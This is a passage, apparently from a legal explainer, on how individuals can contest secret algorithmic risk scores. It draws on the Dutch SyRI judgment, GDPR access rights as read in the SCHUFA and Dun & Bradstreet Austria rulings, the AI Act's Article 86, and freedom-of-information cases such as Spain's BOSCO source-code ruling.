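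The court still had to decide whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. It started from a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about fingerprints and DNA that the United Kingdom had kept. The European court had held that a state claiming to pioneer a new technology has a special responsibility to find the right balance. The Netherlands had made no such claim, but the Hague court applied the duty anyway, because people find it hard to gauge how a system like SyRI affects them and the law must protect them against abuse.

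The court then interpreted Article 8 using the principles of EU data-protection law, above all transparency. The legislation did not specify which facts could justify suspicion, what type of algorithm the model used or how the analysts made their selection. The state said that the inspectorate had validated the model, but the court could not examine the validation. The court doubted that anyone could defend herself against a risk report under these conditions. People whom SyRI had cleared could not check whether the processing of their data had been justified either.

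The core of the ruling was that the state had to show that the interference was proportionate. It could not do so if nobody could check what the system did and what prevented abuse. The court did not require every model to be public, since it left room for "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". An independent body with access to the model might have been enough. The judges recorded the state's reason for secrecy without deciding whether it was a good one, although *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor*, by Human Rights Watch, reported that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked.

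Each agency in SyRI judged whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body assessed the combined set beforehand. A national steering group advised the minister, but its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out one data-protection impact assessment for the legislation and none for the five projects that followed. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the 17 categories would exclude.

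The lack of notice made the interference more serious. The state pointed out that a report could not be the sole basis for a penalty and might not lead to an investigation. The court still found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, because several agencies could use it for up to 20 months and prosecutors could obtain it, without the person's knowledge.

The court also insisted on transparency because of the risk of hidden bias. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that looking for fraud there would uncover more of it and so confirm the districts' reputation. The court did not find the choice of districts necessarily disproportionate. But it saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background, and it could not tell whether the safeguards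 dealt with that risk. The analysts' check for errors was not enough, because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

The court ruled on the legislation without knowing whether the model was harmful. The model may only have compared a few addresses, but the law left room for deep learning and let the inspectorate change the model after each project. Proof that the current model was harmless would not have resolved the judges' concerns about the law.

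### What the court did not decide

The court found that the legislation gave no means of telling whether the risk of discrimination was under control, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It did not rule on the right to a fair hearing, the right to an effective remedy, or whether SyRI broke specific rules of EU data-protection law, including the ban on certain fully automated decisions. The case did not include any individual's risk report.

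The claimants had also asked for the risk models from two projects. The court refused, saying that they could seek the models in the administrative courts and that the state did not have to hand them over merely because the legislation was unlawful. In its AERIUS ruling, by contrast, the Raad van State had required the authorities to publish the assumptions behind their nitrogen software. The Hague court also refused to order the state to destroy all the data it had collected. The ruling therefore gave people whom SyRI had already flagged neither an explanation nor a corrected record.

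The court held that using risk profiles to enforce the law does not in itself violate Article 8. It set aside only the provisions on SyRI and left in force a general power for agencies to share data to combat fraud. Campaigners have sometimes described the outcome more broadly. *SyRI risk profiling*, a page by Privacy First, one of the claimants, presents it as an order to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis.

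### Why the claimants needed no access, and who else could use this route

Eric Loomis and the Canadian visa applicants had to connect a tool to a mistake in their own cases, which secrecy made difficult. The SyRI claimants challenged the legislation itself. Once everyone agreed that the legislation interfered with private life, the state had to justify it, but because the system was secret, the state lacked the evidence it needed.

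This argument requires the challenger to show an interference with a protected right. Pooling tax, housing and debt records clearly qualifies, but interference may be harder to show for a challenger who objects only to a badly calculated score. The Convention also applies only in the European countries that belong to it.

The claimant must also be entitled to sue. The court rejected the two authors' claims because they had not shown a concrete link between their lives and SyRI's data processing, and it was not enough that the law allowed SyRI to process almost anyone's data. Few people could have shown more, because the government did not have to tell them whether SyRI had processed their data. The case could proceed because Dutch law allows organisations to sue on behalf of the interests they represent. Without such a rule, the secrecy could have prevented the court from deciding whether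 it was lawful.

The state did not appeal, so the judgment is final and no higher court has reviewed its reasoning. The Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for most benefit cases, had previously accepted the use of file comparisons to choose whom to inspect. The Hague judges distinguished those cases because they involved limited data and objectively justified profiles. A future government could try to defend a smaller system on the same basis.

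### Profiling after the judgment

Rotterdam and several other municipalities had stopped using SyRI in 2019, while the case was under way. Similar projects continued elsewhere. *The Algorithm Addiction*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes how a freedom-of-information request to the city of Utrecht led journalists to a fraud project in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood. They found that dozens of poor neighbourhoods had been profiled in the same way.

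The documents contained lists of indicators, which the SyRI claimants had never obtained for their case. Having a baby as a single mother on welfare could get a resident flagged. So could having a partner abroad, an indicator that could easily single out people with an immigration background. These lists came from other projects, however, and do not reveal SyRI's own model. After further requests to 21 municipalities, the government said it would halt all neighbourhood projects to detect benefit fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*.

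Parliament has since legislated for some other forms of data sharing. The Data Processing by Partnerships Act took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships in care and security, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). Their work includes fighting organised crime and money laundering. The act, officially published in Staatsblad as *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), addresses several weaknesses that the Hague court found in the SyRI legislation. A partnership that uses automated analysis must give the public an accessible explanation of its patterns and indicators, or of the other logic behind it. It may not use algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check. Someone must review each result before the partnership passes it on. The partnership must also commission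 regular privacy audits and send the results to the data protection authority.

A challenger could use these rules without rearguing the SyRI case, but they have gaps. The act does not expressly require a partnership to publish points or cut-offs. Its rules on automated analysis cover only the forms that the government designates by decree, and the agencies can still share data under other laws. A committee must assess whether new processing is lawful, but the partners set it up themselves and it only gives advice, much like SyRI's steering group. Critics called the bill "Super-SyRI", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, and the trade publication Computable reports that the FNV and the National Client Council opposed it.

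The government also runs a public algorithm register, launched in early 2022, which held 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Someone who suspects that a tool played a part in a decision can look there first. But agencies have no general statutory duty to register their algorithms, and in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025) the junior interior minister declined to propose one for now. Under a government letter of November 2025, agencies may also leave out algorithms, or risk indicators that people could manipulate, if they can justify doing so. The state could therefore still cite the risk of manipulation to keep a model secret, as it did with SyRI.

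The information agencies publish is often of limited use. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that government auditors examined 37 register entries from ten national bodies. The field for impact assessments was empty in two-thirds of them, and outsiders could not understand a third of the entries. Half of the bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought. According to one entry in the register, the health inspectorate uses a decision tree to prioritise new care providers for supervision. This gives a provider more information than SyRI's subjects had, but the state also described SyRI as a decision tree, and the court could not check that claim.

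From December 2027, certain organisations will have to carry out a test before using high-risk AI, according to Monterie (2026) in *AP waarschuwt*. In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann point out that the EU's AI Act excludes systems that run solely on rules written by people. Only 13 of the 273 high-impact algorithms that Dutch ministries identified count as high-risk under the act. If SyRI was the simple decision tree that the state described, the act might not have covered it either.

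Their draft bill would close this gap by requiring agencies to test risk-profiling algorithms for discrimination, publish the results in the register and mention them in letters to the people affected. Someone flagged by a system like SyRI could then learn of the profiling from a letter and look up which characteristics the agency had tested.

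## Data-protection rights and review by the court alone

The Hague court did not decide whether SyRI broke the detailed rules of EU data-protection law. Those rules help someone who wants evidence about her own case, because she can use them without suing or first showing that a tool made a mistake. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it processes about her. If it has made an automated decision about her, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know what consequences to expect.

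The copy shows her the inputs and usually the score. The explanation is harder to get, because Article 15(1)(h) guarantees it only for the decisions that Article 22 covers. These are decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for her or affect her about as seriously. Article 22 bans such decisions unless she explicitly consents, a contract with her requires them, or EU or national law authorises them and protects her interests. A government agency will normally need such a law, which must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

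An agency whose officials sign every decision can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, so it owes the claimant no explanation. A German credit agency tried a version of this argument.

### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden.

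That court put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in what the lender does. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because a bank generally does not have the information. The Houston teachers faced the same obstacle because their school district did not have a copy of the scoring program.

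For government decisions, this makes an official's signature less important than how closely officials follow the score. The British streaming tool would have been a borderline case, since caseworkers still approved almost half of the red applications. (British courts do not have to follow the ruling, which came after the UK left the EU.)

It is less certain how the law applies when an agency calculates the score itself and its own official then decides. The CJEU's reasoning about a determining role seems to fit, but the case concerned a company that passed its scores to others, and part of the court's concern was that a person might be unable to get the information from either the company or the recipient of the score.

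If the score counts as a decision, the challenger may not need an explanation. Article 22 makes the decision unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. A claimant can argue that point from the legislation, as the SyRI claimants did.

### The ten-euro phone contract

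After SCHUFA settled when a person can demand an explanation, a case from Vienna settled what it must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

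That judgment was final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused. The city thought the company had done enough, although it had sent CK nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what it should order the company to produce. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that the company had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK had received for each factor;
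- the ranges within which different data earn the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation against them. The Vienna judges thought that without such a check, a company could send a false explanation and nobody would know. They asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

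In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February, the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which data the company had used, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from giving one. In paragraph 62 the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

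In paragraph 59, the judges held that an organisation does not meet its duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. They also cited guidance by European data protection regulators, under which an organisation need not disclose the full algorithm. This approach makes sense for most people who receive a refusal letter, but it is less helpful to a challenger with an expert. Cynthia Rudin or the Houston teachers' witness would have wanted the formula itself. The ruling does not stop an organisation from sending the formula as well, but Article 15(1)(h) gives the challenger no clear right to it.

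The CJEU accepted only some of the checks the Vienna judges wanted. CK can use the ordinary right to a copy of her data to verify it. If the company had made a different profile of her for the phone operator, she can ask for that too, and the company must explain why the two results differ. But the CJEU did not give her the list of other people's scores. It treated those people's data in the same way as trade secrets.

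Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held in paragraph 75 that a country cannot do this, because the interests must be weighed in each case. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court decides whether the person may see all of it or only part, but a trade secret cannot justify withholding everything.

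More than five years after CK won her final judgment, the case still had to go back to the national court in Vienna, because the CJEU interprets the law but does not decide the dispute.

### Public bodies, police and national exceptions

Both rulings concerned private companies, but the GDPR also applies to public authorities, and Articles 15 and 22 do not distinguish between the two. The CJEU's press release on CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that such a ruling binds other national courts facing a similar issue. A Dutch or Polish court hearing a claim against a benefits agency must therefore read Article 15(1)(h) the same way.

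The GDPR does not cover police and prosecutors when they are preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. Under the separate directive that governs that work, the information a person can request does not include the logic of an automated decision. The GDPR does not cover national security either. A European defendant in Eric Loomis's position would probably have to rely on the rules of criminal procedure.

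The right of access applies to tax and benefits agencies, but Article 23 lets legislators restrict it for purposes such as taxation, social security and the protection of other people's rights. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The law that creates it must specify, where relevant, which data and organisations it covers and what safeguards prevent abuse. It should also provide for people to be told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose.

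An agency cannot refuse to explain a decision just by asserting that doing so would help people cheat. It needs a law that permits the refusal, and the Austrian example suggests that a law that always puts secrecy first is open to challenge. However, that judgment was about trade secrets, and a government would argue that a fraud model deserves more protection than a company's formula.

### What an air passenger must understand

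The CJEU had already considered how much a state may keep secret when it is looking for terrorists. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human-rights group challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the CJEU upheld the directive, but only by reading strict safeguards into it.

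The judges ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. They reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had produced a match, which could deprive the passenger of an effective way to challenge it. Staff must review every match themselves and keep records, and the authorities may not make a decision that significantly harms a passenger based on the automated result alone.

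How much the passenger may learn depends on whether she has gone to court. Before she does, the authorities can keep the criteria from her under paragraph 210, but they must make sure she understands enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue. Once she sues, paragraph 211 requires that the judge be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat.

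Suppose the criteria pick out people who pay cash for a one-way ticket the day before a flight. The authorities might at first tell her only that she was matched because of how she booked. In court she would see the three features and could try to show that they mostly catch people of one ethnic origin. The CJEU said that even neutrally worded criteria must not do this.

The passenger would get more than CK was promised, because the judge in CK's case may decide to show CK only part of the material. The difference may arise because CK was enforcing a right to an explanation, while the passenger would be contesting the decision itself, where the right to an effective remedy is stronger. Someone who receives a partial explanation under the GDPR could still argue, in a lawsuit over the decision, that she needs the rest.

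### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. High-risk systems are broadly those used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as access to essential services, law enforcement or migration control. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes that the right covers decisions in which a human took part. A challenger would therefore not have to prove that the official had merely followed the system's output.

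It is doubtful whether she can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the act's duties.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025, with two further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, the general date |
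| Classification of Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties that follow | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems that public authorities already use and do not significantly change | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But Article 86 protects only people affected by high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that Annex III already lists the uses in question. The agency would have a good reply, because the developer's duty to supply the instructions an agency could use to explain its decision is also postponed. Until a court decides, relying on Article 86 alone would be unwise.

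Whether a system is high-risk can be disputed. Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, reports in *AI Act* that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Developers can, however, exempt a system themselves if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. They cannot exempt systems that profile people, which should keep most risk scores in the category. A spreadsheet like Chinook, if it counted as AI, would be easier to exempt.

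### The benefits tool again

The invented benefits tool adds 2 points for each missed report, 3 for being under 25 and 1 for each recent change of address, and flags anyone with at least 6. People wrote these rules, so the AI Act would probably not cover the tool. The GDPR gives a right to an explanation if the flag amounts to a decision. A flag that automatically stops a claimant's payments amounts to a decision, but one that only sends a file to an investigator probably does not.

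Suppose it stops them. The claimant is 23 and has 7 points, because a clerk entered one move twice. She asks for a copy of her data and spots the duplicate. She also asks for an explanation, and the agency could tell her any of these things without revealing the points:

- With one change of address fewer, she would still have been flagged.
- If she had not missed a report, she would not have been flagged.
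- If she had been 25, she would not have been flagged.

If she hears all three, she knows that correcting the address will not help her and that her age made the difference. If the agency volunteers only the statement about the missed report, it tells the truth but does not reveal the effect of her age. It must still tell her that it used her age, so she can ask what would have happened if she had been older. The CJEU suggested describing how changes in the data that the organisation took into account would affect the result, which supports asking about each item.

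She will not learn from any of this whether the flags are accurate, because Article 15 covers the processing of her data and gives her no right to the validation study.

### What a judge can do alone

If a company had supplied the tool and claimed the points as a trade secret, the agency would have to show them to the authority or the court. In this kind of closed review, a judge or regulator inspects material that the challenger cannot see. That is a clear improvement on the cases of Loomis and the SyRI claimants, in which neither the challengers nor the judges saw the scoring method. A judge who has the points can check whether the agency's explanation matches the calculation, and can reject a claim of secrecy over something the company has already published. The challenger doesn't have to pay an expert. A regulator can also demand whatever it needs for its work, including other people's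 scores, and its staff must keep the information confidential.

The judge and the claimant each have only part of the information needed to find the mistake and assess its effect. The judge sees 7 points and a cut-off of 6, and finds no mistake. The claimant knows that one move is a duplicate, but not how many points a move adds. Here the mistake is harmless, but with a cut-off of 7 it would have caused the flag and might have gone unnoticed. The judge can avoid this by asking the claimant for corrections, recalculating the score and telling her the result, without showing her the points.

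A judge can easily review three rules without the challenger's help, but a model with hundreds of inputs is hard to review that way. Most judges cannot tell from a list of weights whether a model treats young people unfairly, and if only the company is there to explain it, they will hear only the company's account. The Vienna court needed an expert just to decide what to ask for. Under the protective order in New York, the parole applicants at least had someone on their own side who could read the formula. CK would have to trust that the judge asked the right questions, and she could hardly appeal against a mistake in reasoning about documents she had never seen.

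A company may also be able to avoid the inspection. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, suggests that companies prepare a simple explanation so that they do not have to disclose their algorithms. Companies that do this may well explain their decisions better. But a company must hand over a secret only when the explanation it owes the person contains that secret, so if a court accepts a few plain sentences as sufficient, it may never look at the algorithm's weights.

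The Vienna judges took the idea of showing secrets to the court alone from the EU's directive on trade secrets. That directive lets a judge limit who sees confidential documents in a trade-secret lawsuit, but at least one person from each side and their lawyers must have access. The CJEU quoted this rule without saying whether someone in CK's position, or her lawyer, should have the same access. The rule does not govern requests under the GDPR, but it is odd that a firm accused of stealing a formula may send someone to read it, while a person harmed by the formula may have to leave that to the judge. A national court could still give her or her lawyer some access, since the CJEU allows it to order partial disclosure.

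## Freedom-of-information requests for source code

A freedom-of-information request can make public a scoring formula that closed review would show only to a judge. Many countries have laws that let people request documents from public bodies. The requester doesn't need to have received a decision, suffered harm or started a lawsuit, and usually doesn't have to give a reason. The two Dutch authors whom the Hague court turned away in the SyRI case could have made such a request.

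A requester can usually publish what she receives, so the next challenger can use it too, unlike the formulas disclosed in the New York parole case.

An agency answering a freedom-of-information request considers whether the law exempts the material, while a court in a lawsuit considers whether a party needs it. Spain's transparency law, for example, lists twelve interests that can justify a refusal. Of these, commercial interests, intellectual property, security and law enforcement matter most for software. A stronger public interest in disclosure overrides many exemptions.

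Requests also cover only records that already exist. An Australian tribunal confirmed in 2021 that an agency need not create a new record to answer a request, according to *Information access case notes* from the New South Wales Information and Privacy Commission. A requester can therefore ask for an existing validation study but can't make the agency carry one out.

### A discount that a program decides

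Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*. A household qualifies if its income is below a threshold, which is higher in circumstances such as disability or single parenthood. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income.

People apply to an electricity supplier, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program owned by the ministry for ecological transition. BOSCO checks official databases and tells the supplier whether the applicant meets the requirements. The supplier must follow the result, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment on the program, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). The supplier doesn't learn why BOSCO turned someone down, which protects the applicant's privacy but also means nobody can tell her the reason.

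Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, heard from people who thought BOSCO had wrongly rejected them. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the European free-software organisation FSFE, describes one of them, a retired widow whose pension entitled her to the discount regardless of her income. Civio concluded that the program was wrongly refusing widows. It also found that BOSCO asked large families for a consent the law did not require.

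Only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount in 2019, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). The previous government had expected 2.5 million. But Civio also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about rejections, so the low uptake does not measure how often BOSCO was wrong.

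### Three refusals

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain, so Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the national freedom-of-information authority. The ministry then argued that source code was not public information. It also argued that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, and that others could copy the program.

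In February 2019 the council rejected the security argument because the ministry had hardly tried to support it. The council ordered the ministry to release the specification and the test results, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. Civio received a description of what the program was supposed to do and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

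Civio sued for the code. In court, the government relied on more exemptions than the council had accepted, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that the government could do so. A requester who defeats an agency's first reason for secrecy may therefore face several others.

A judge ruled against Civio in December 2021, holding that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked. The judge also accepted evidence from two government technical reports that an attacker could search the code for undiscovered flaws. The attacker might then use such a flaw to see tax records, or to learn that an applicant was disabled or had suffered gender-based violence. Near the end of the case, Civio offered to accept only the part of the code that made the decision, but the judge refused to consider this because it was a new claim.

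The Audiencia Nacional, a national court, upheld the ruling in April 2024. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) reports that the court accepted, among other things, that an attacker could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The government's best argument was that the requirements for the discount are in published law, so a rejected applicant can prove that she meets them without showing that the software made a mistake. This works for someone who knows the rules well enough to complain. But BOSCO gave no reasons, so other applicants might have believed the rejection was correct.

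### The Supreme Court orders disclosure

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Transparency Council had changed its position on algorithms and stopped defending its decision. The court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025.

Civio had argued that BOSCO was effectively a legal rule written in computer language, and that copyright does not protect legal rules. The court disagreed, and Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied. But the court held that an exemption does not automatically justify a refusal. The government had to show that refusing was proportionate to the harm it would prevent.

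Copyright mainly allows creators to recover their investment. The court reasoned that this matters much less when the state has written a program to carry out a public duty and isn't competing with anyone. The risk that someone would exploit the code without permission did not outweigh the public interest in checking it.

The court added that the government could reduce that risk by setting conditions, such as a ban on distributing the code or a duty of confidentiality. Such conditions would remove much of the advantage of a freedom-of-information request, because Civio could look for errors but rejected applicants and other programmers could not read the code themselves, much as under an American protective order. The court's order itself imposes no conditions.

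The court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure increases security risk, but it could decide whether that risk justified secrecy, a question the Audiencia Nacional had not properly weighed. According to one of the technical reports, disclosing source code makes the flaws in any application more severe. The court reasoned that if this were enough to justify secrecy, nobody could ever obtain a government program's code.

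The court also noted that the code contained no applicants' data, and that outside scrutiny can uncover flaws so they can be fixed. Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, but the comparison is imperfect because BOSCO connects to tax and social security records. The court said that agencies can generally foresee the risks and design programs to withstand disclosure. That point is more helpful for new systems than for BOSCO, which began operating in 2017.

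The court looked at what BOSCO did and found that the program made the decision, although the government had called it a mere instrument within an administrative procedure. Spain's data protection authority had reached the same view in November 2024, when it classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court was also concerned that any error would have a "multiplier effect", because the program would repeat it for everyone in the same position, and that no independent authority supervised such programs.

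### What the code can show

The court held that a description of BOSCO's functions was not enough, because only the code would show exactly whether the program followed the law. Suppose the specification correctly says that pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income, but the program rejects anyone above the income threshold before it checks the pension rule. Someone reading the specification would not find the error, and the test cases would reveal it only if they included a minimum-pension recipient with income above the threshold. Civio could not easily run its own tests with invented applicants, because BOSCO looks up real people in official databases.

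Source code reveals less about software that learns its rules from data than about software that applies rules written by people. Quintana Carretero, who drafted the BOSCO judgment, distinguishes the two kinds in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* and notes that in deep learning it is hard to tell how each piece of data affects a prediction. He also writes that effective oversight requires keeping a full record of how a system was built. Anyone requesting information about a system that learns from data should ask for the weights, the validation studies and a description of the training data as well as the code.

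### How far the ruling reaches

Civio says the ruling now applies to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The court was more cautious in its own summary, writing that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. It relied on the facts that BOSCO decided who received a social benefit, gave no reasons and belonged to the state. Someone who wants the code of a privately owned tool, or of one that only advises officials, has a useful precedent but will have to argue again that the balance supports disclosure.

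*Comentario transparencia algoritimca* (2025), a Spanish legal commentary, asks whether the law should allow secrecy by default or require agencies to disclose all their code. The court weighs each case separately, so it adopted neither rule.

Other European courts need not follow it. FSFE notes that a 2016 French law treats source code as a government document that agencies must release in certain circumstances, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, an FSFE volunteer failed to obtain the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates.

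Civio had won the right to the code but still did not have it at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. It had learned of the errors it knew about from applicants' complaints and its own investigation, and by then the ruling had not helped it find any others.

### When a contractor holds the code

In New South Wales, a tenant named O'Brien received a rent subsidy calculated by software. She asked the housing department how the software worked so that she could check the amount. The department gave her some information but not the algorithm, the software specification or the source code. It said the company that created and operated the software held these and owned the intellectual property in them.

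The state's access law has a provision for this problem. The Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Case Summary on Automated decision making and access to information* explains that when an agency pays a company to provide services to the public on its behalf, the contract must give the agency an immediate right to information directly related to those services. The law then treats that information as the agency's own, and anyone can request it.

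This protection fails if the agency leaves the clause out of the contract, because the requester then has no right to the information, even though the law required the clause. The contract also need not cover information whose disclosure would put the company at a substantial commercial disadvantage in its dealings with the agency. It can be unclear whether the rule applies to software, because a company that calculates subsidies could argue that it serves the department rather than the tenants.

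In *O'Brien v Secretary, Department of Communities and Justice* (2022), the tribunal ruled in favour of the supplier's rights. The Information and Privacy Commission NSW warned in its note on the case that outsourcing can limit a citizen's right of access. The commission also publishes a model clause for agencies to put in their contracts.

O'Brien wanted to check a calculation that affected her own rent, so she had a stronger personal reason to see the code than Civio, which was not applying for a discount. But a freedom-of-information law gives that reason little weight when the agency doesn't hold the document. The Spanish ministry owned BOSCO, so it could not object that it didn't hold the code.

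In *Ireland v Central Coast Council*, a later New South Wales case, the tribunal confirmed that source code and algorithms can count as records, and that an agency claiming not to hold them must produce evidence. In another case, it allowed an agency to let someone view material without copying it, because a copy would have infringed copyright. This would be a reasonable compromise for source code if the requester could bring a programmer.

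### Commercial secrets under American law

In the United States, Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they have obtained from someone else. For decades, if a company had been required to supply the information, most federal courts allowed an agency to withhold it only if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

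The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on food-stamp sales at individual stores. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary. Software suppliers usually keep their formulas private and often negotiate for secrecy, so they can meet this standard easily.

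Requesters still have an argument, because a 2016 amendment to the act bars agencies from withholding information unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the commercial or financial interests of the information's owner. The agency therefore has to explain how disclosure would cause that harm, which the court found the FDA had done.

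Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act does not cover a formula that an agency's own staff wrote, since the agency did not obtain it from anyone else. The act applies only to federal agencies, so a prisoner who wants to know how a state uses COMPAS has to rely on that state's public records law, as the Houston teachers did when they asked for the equations behind their scores.

### The sham-marriage tool

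The hardest requests concern tools that choose whom to investigate. The British Home Office, for example, uses one on couples who plan to marry when one or both lack a settled right to live in the UK. The tool flags some couples for investigation because their marriage might be a sham meant to gain an immigration advantage.

Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain an equality assessment of the tool. The assessment showed that the tool flagged couples of some nationalities unusually often, including Greeks, Albanians, Bulgarians and Romanians. The Home Office would not release the full list of criteria. British law exempts information if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control, unless the public interest in releasing it is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it.

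This evidence is useful to someone who suspects discrimination, but it does not show whether the tool uses nationality itself as a sign of risk, uses something associated with nationality, or correctly identifies groups in which sham marriages are more common. To find out, that person would need the tool's criteria and the results of the investigations.

The Home Office has a better case for secrecy than the Spanish ministry did. A couple who know that the Home Office looks for a particular sign might be able to hide it, whereas someone who learns how BOSCO works still has to meet the income limit, which BOSCO checks against official records. The Spanish government also cited its inspection functions as a reason to withhold BOSCO's code, but the Supreme Court dismissed this because nobody had explained how it applied. The court therefore did not decide how to treat a serious argument of this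 kind.

### Finding out what to ask for

A requester has to identify the documents she wants, which is difficult if she doesn't know the tool exists. Sometimes officials have mentioned the tool elsewhere. In *Business case and pilot for data matching*, a request posted on the Australian site Right to Know, someone asked for documents describing the data matching that led to Robodebt, citing a department's answer to a parliamentary committee.

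Public registers, such as the Dutch one, can provide the same kind of lead. In the UK, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing their tools, including the supplier, the data used and the assessments carried out. A requester who reads an entry can ask for a named assessment instead of "everything about the algorithm", which an agency might refuse as too costly to find.

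The government published the standard in 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. By January 2025 only 33 records had been published, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Departments may leave out sensitive details, so a register is likely to be least informative about fraud and immigration tools.

In the United States, federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate information in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported using AI. The inventories do not cover state agencies, which run most of the country's prisons and benefit offices, and a simple program like BOSCO might not count as AI. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that an agency has no tool.

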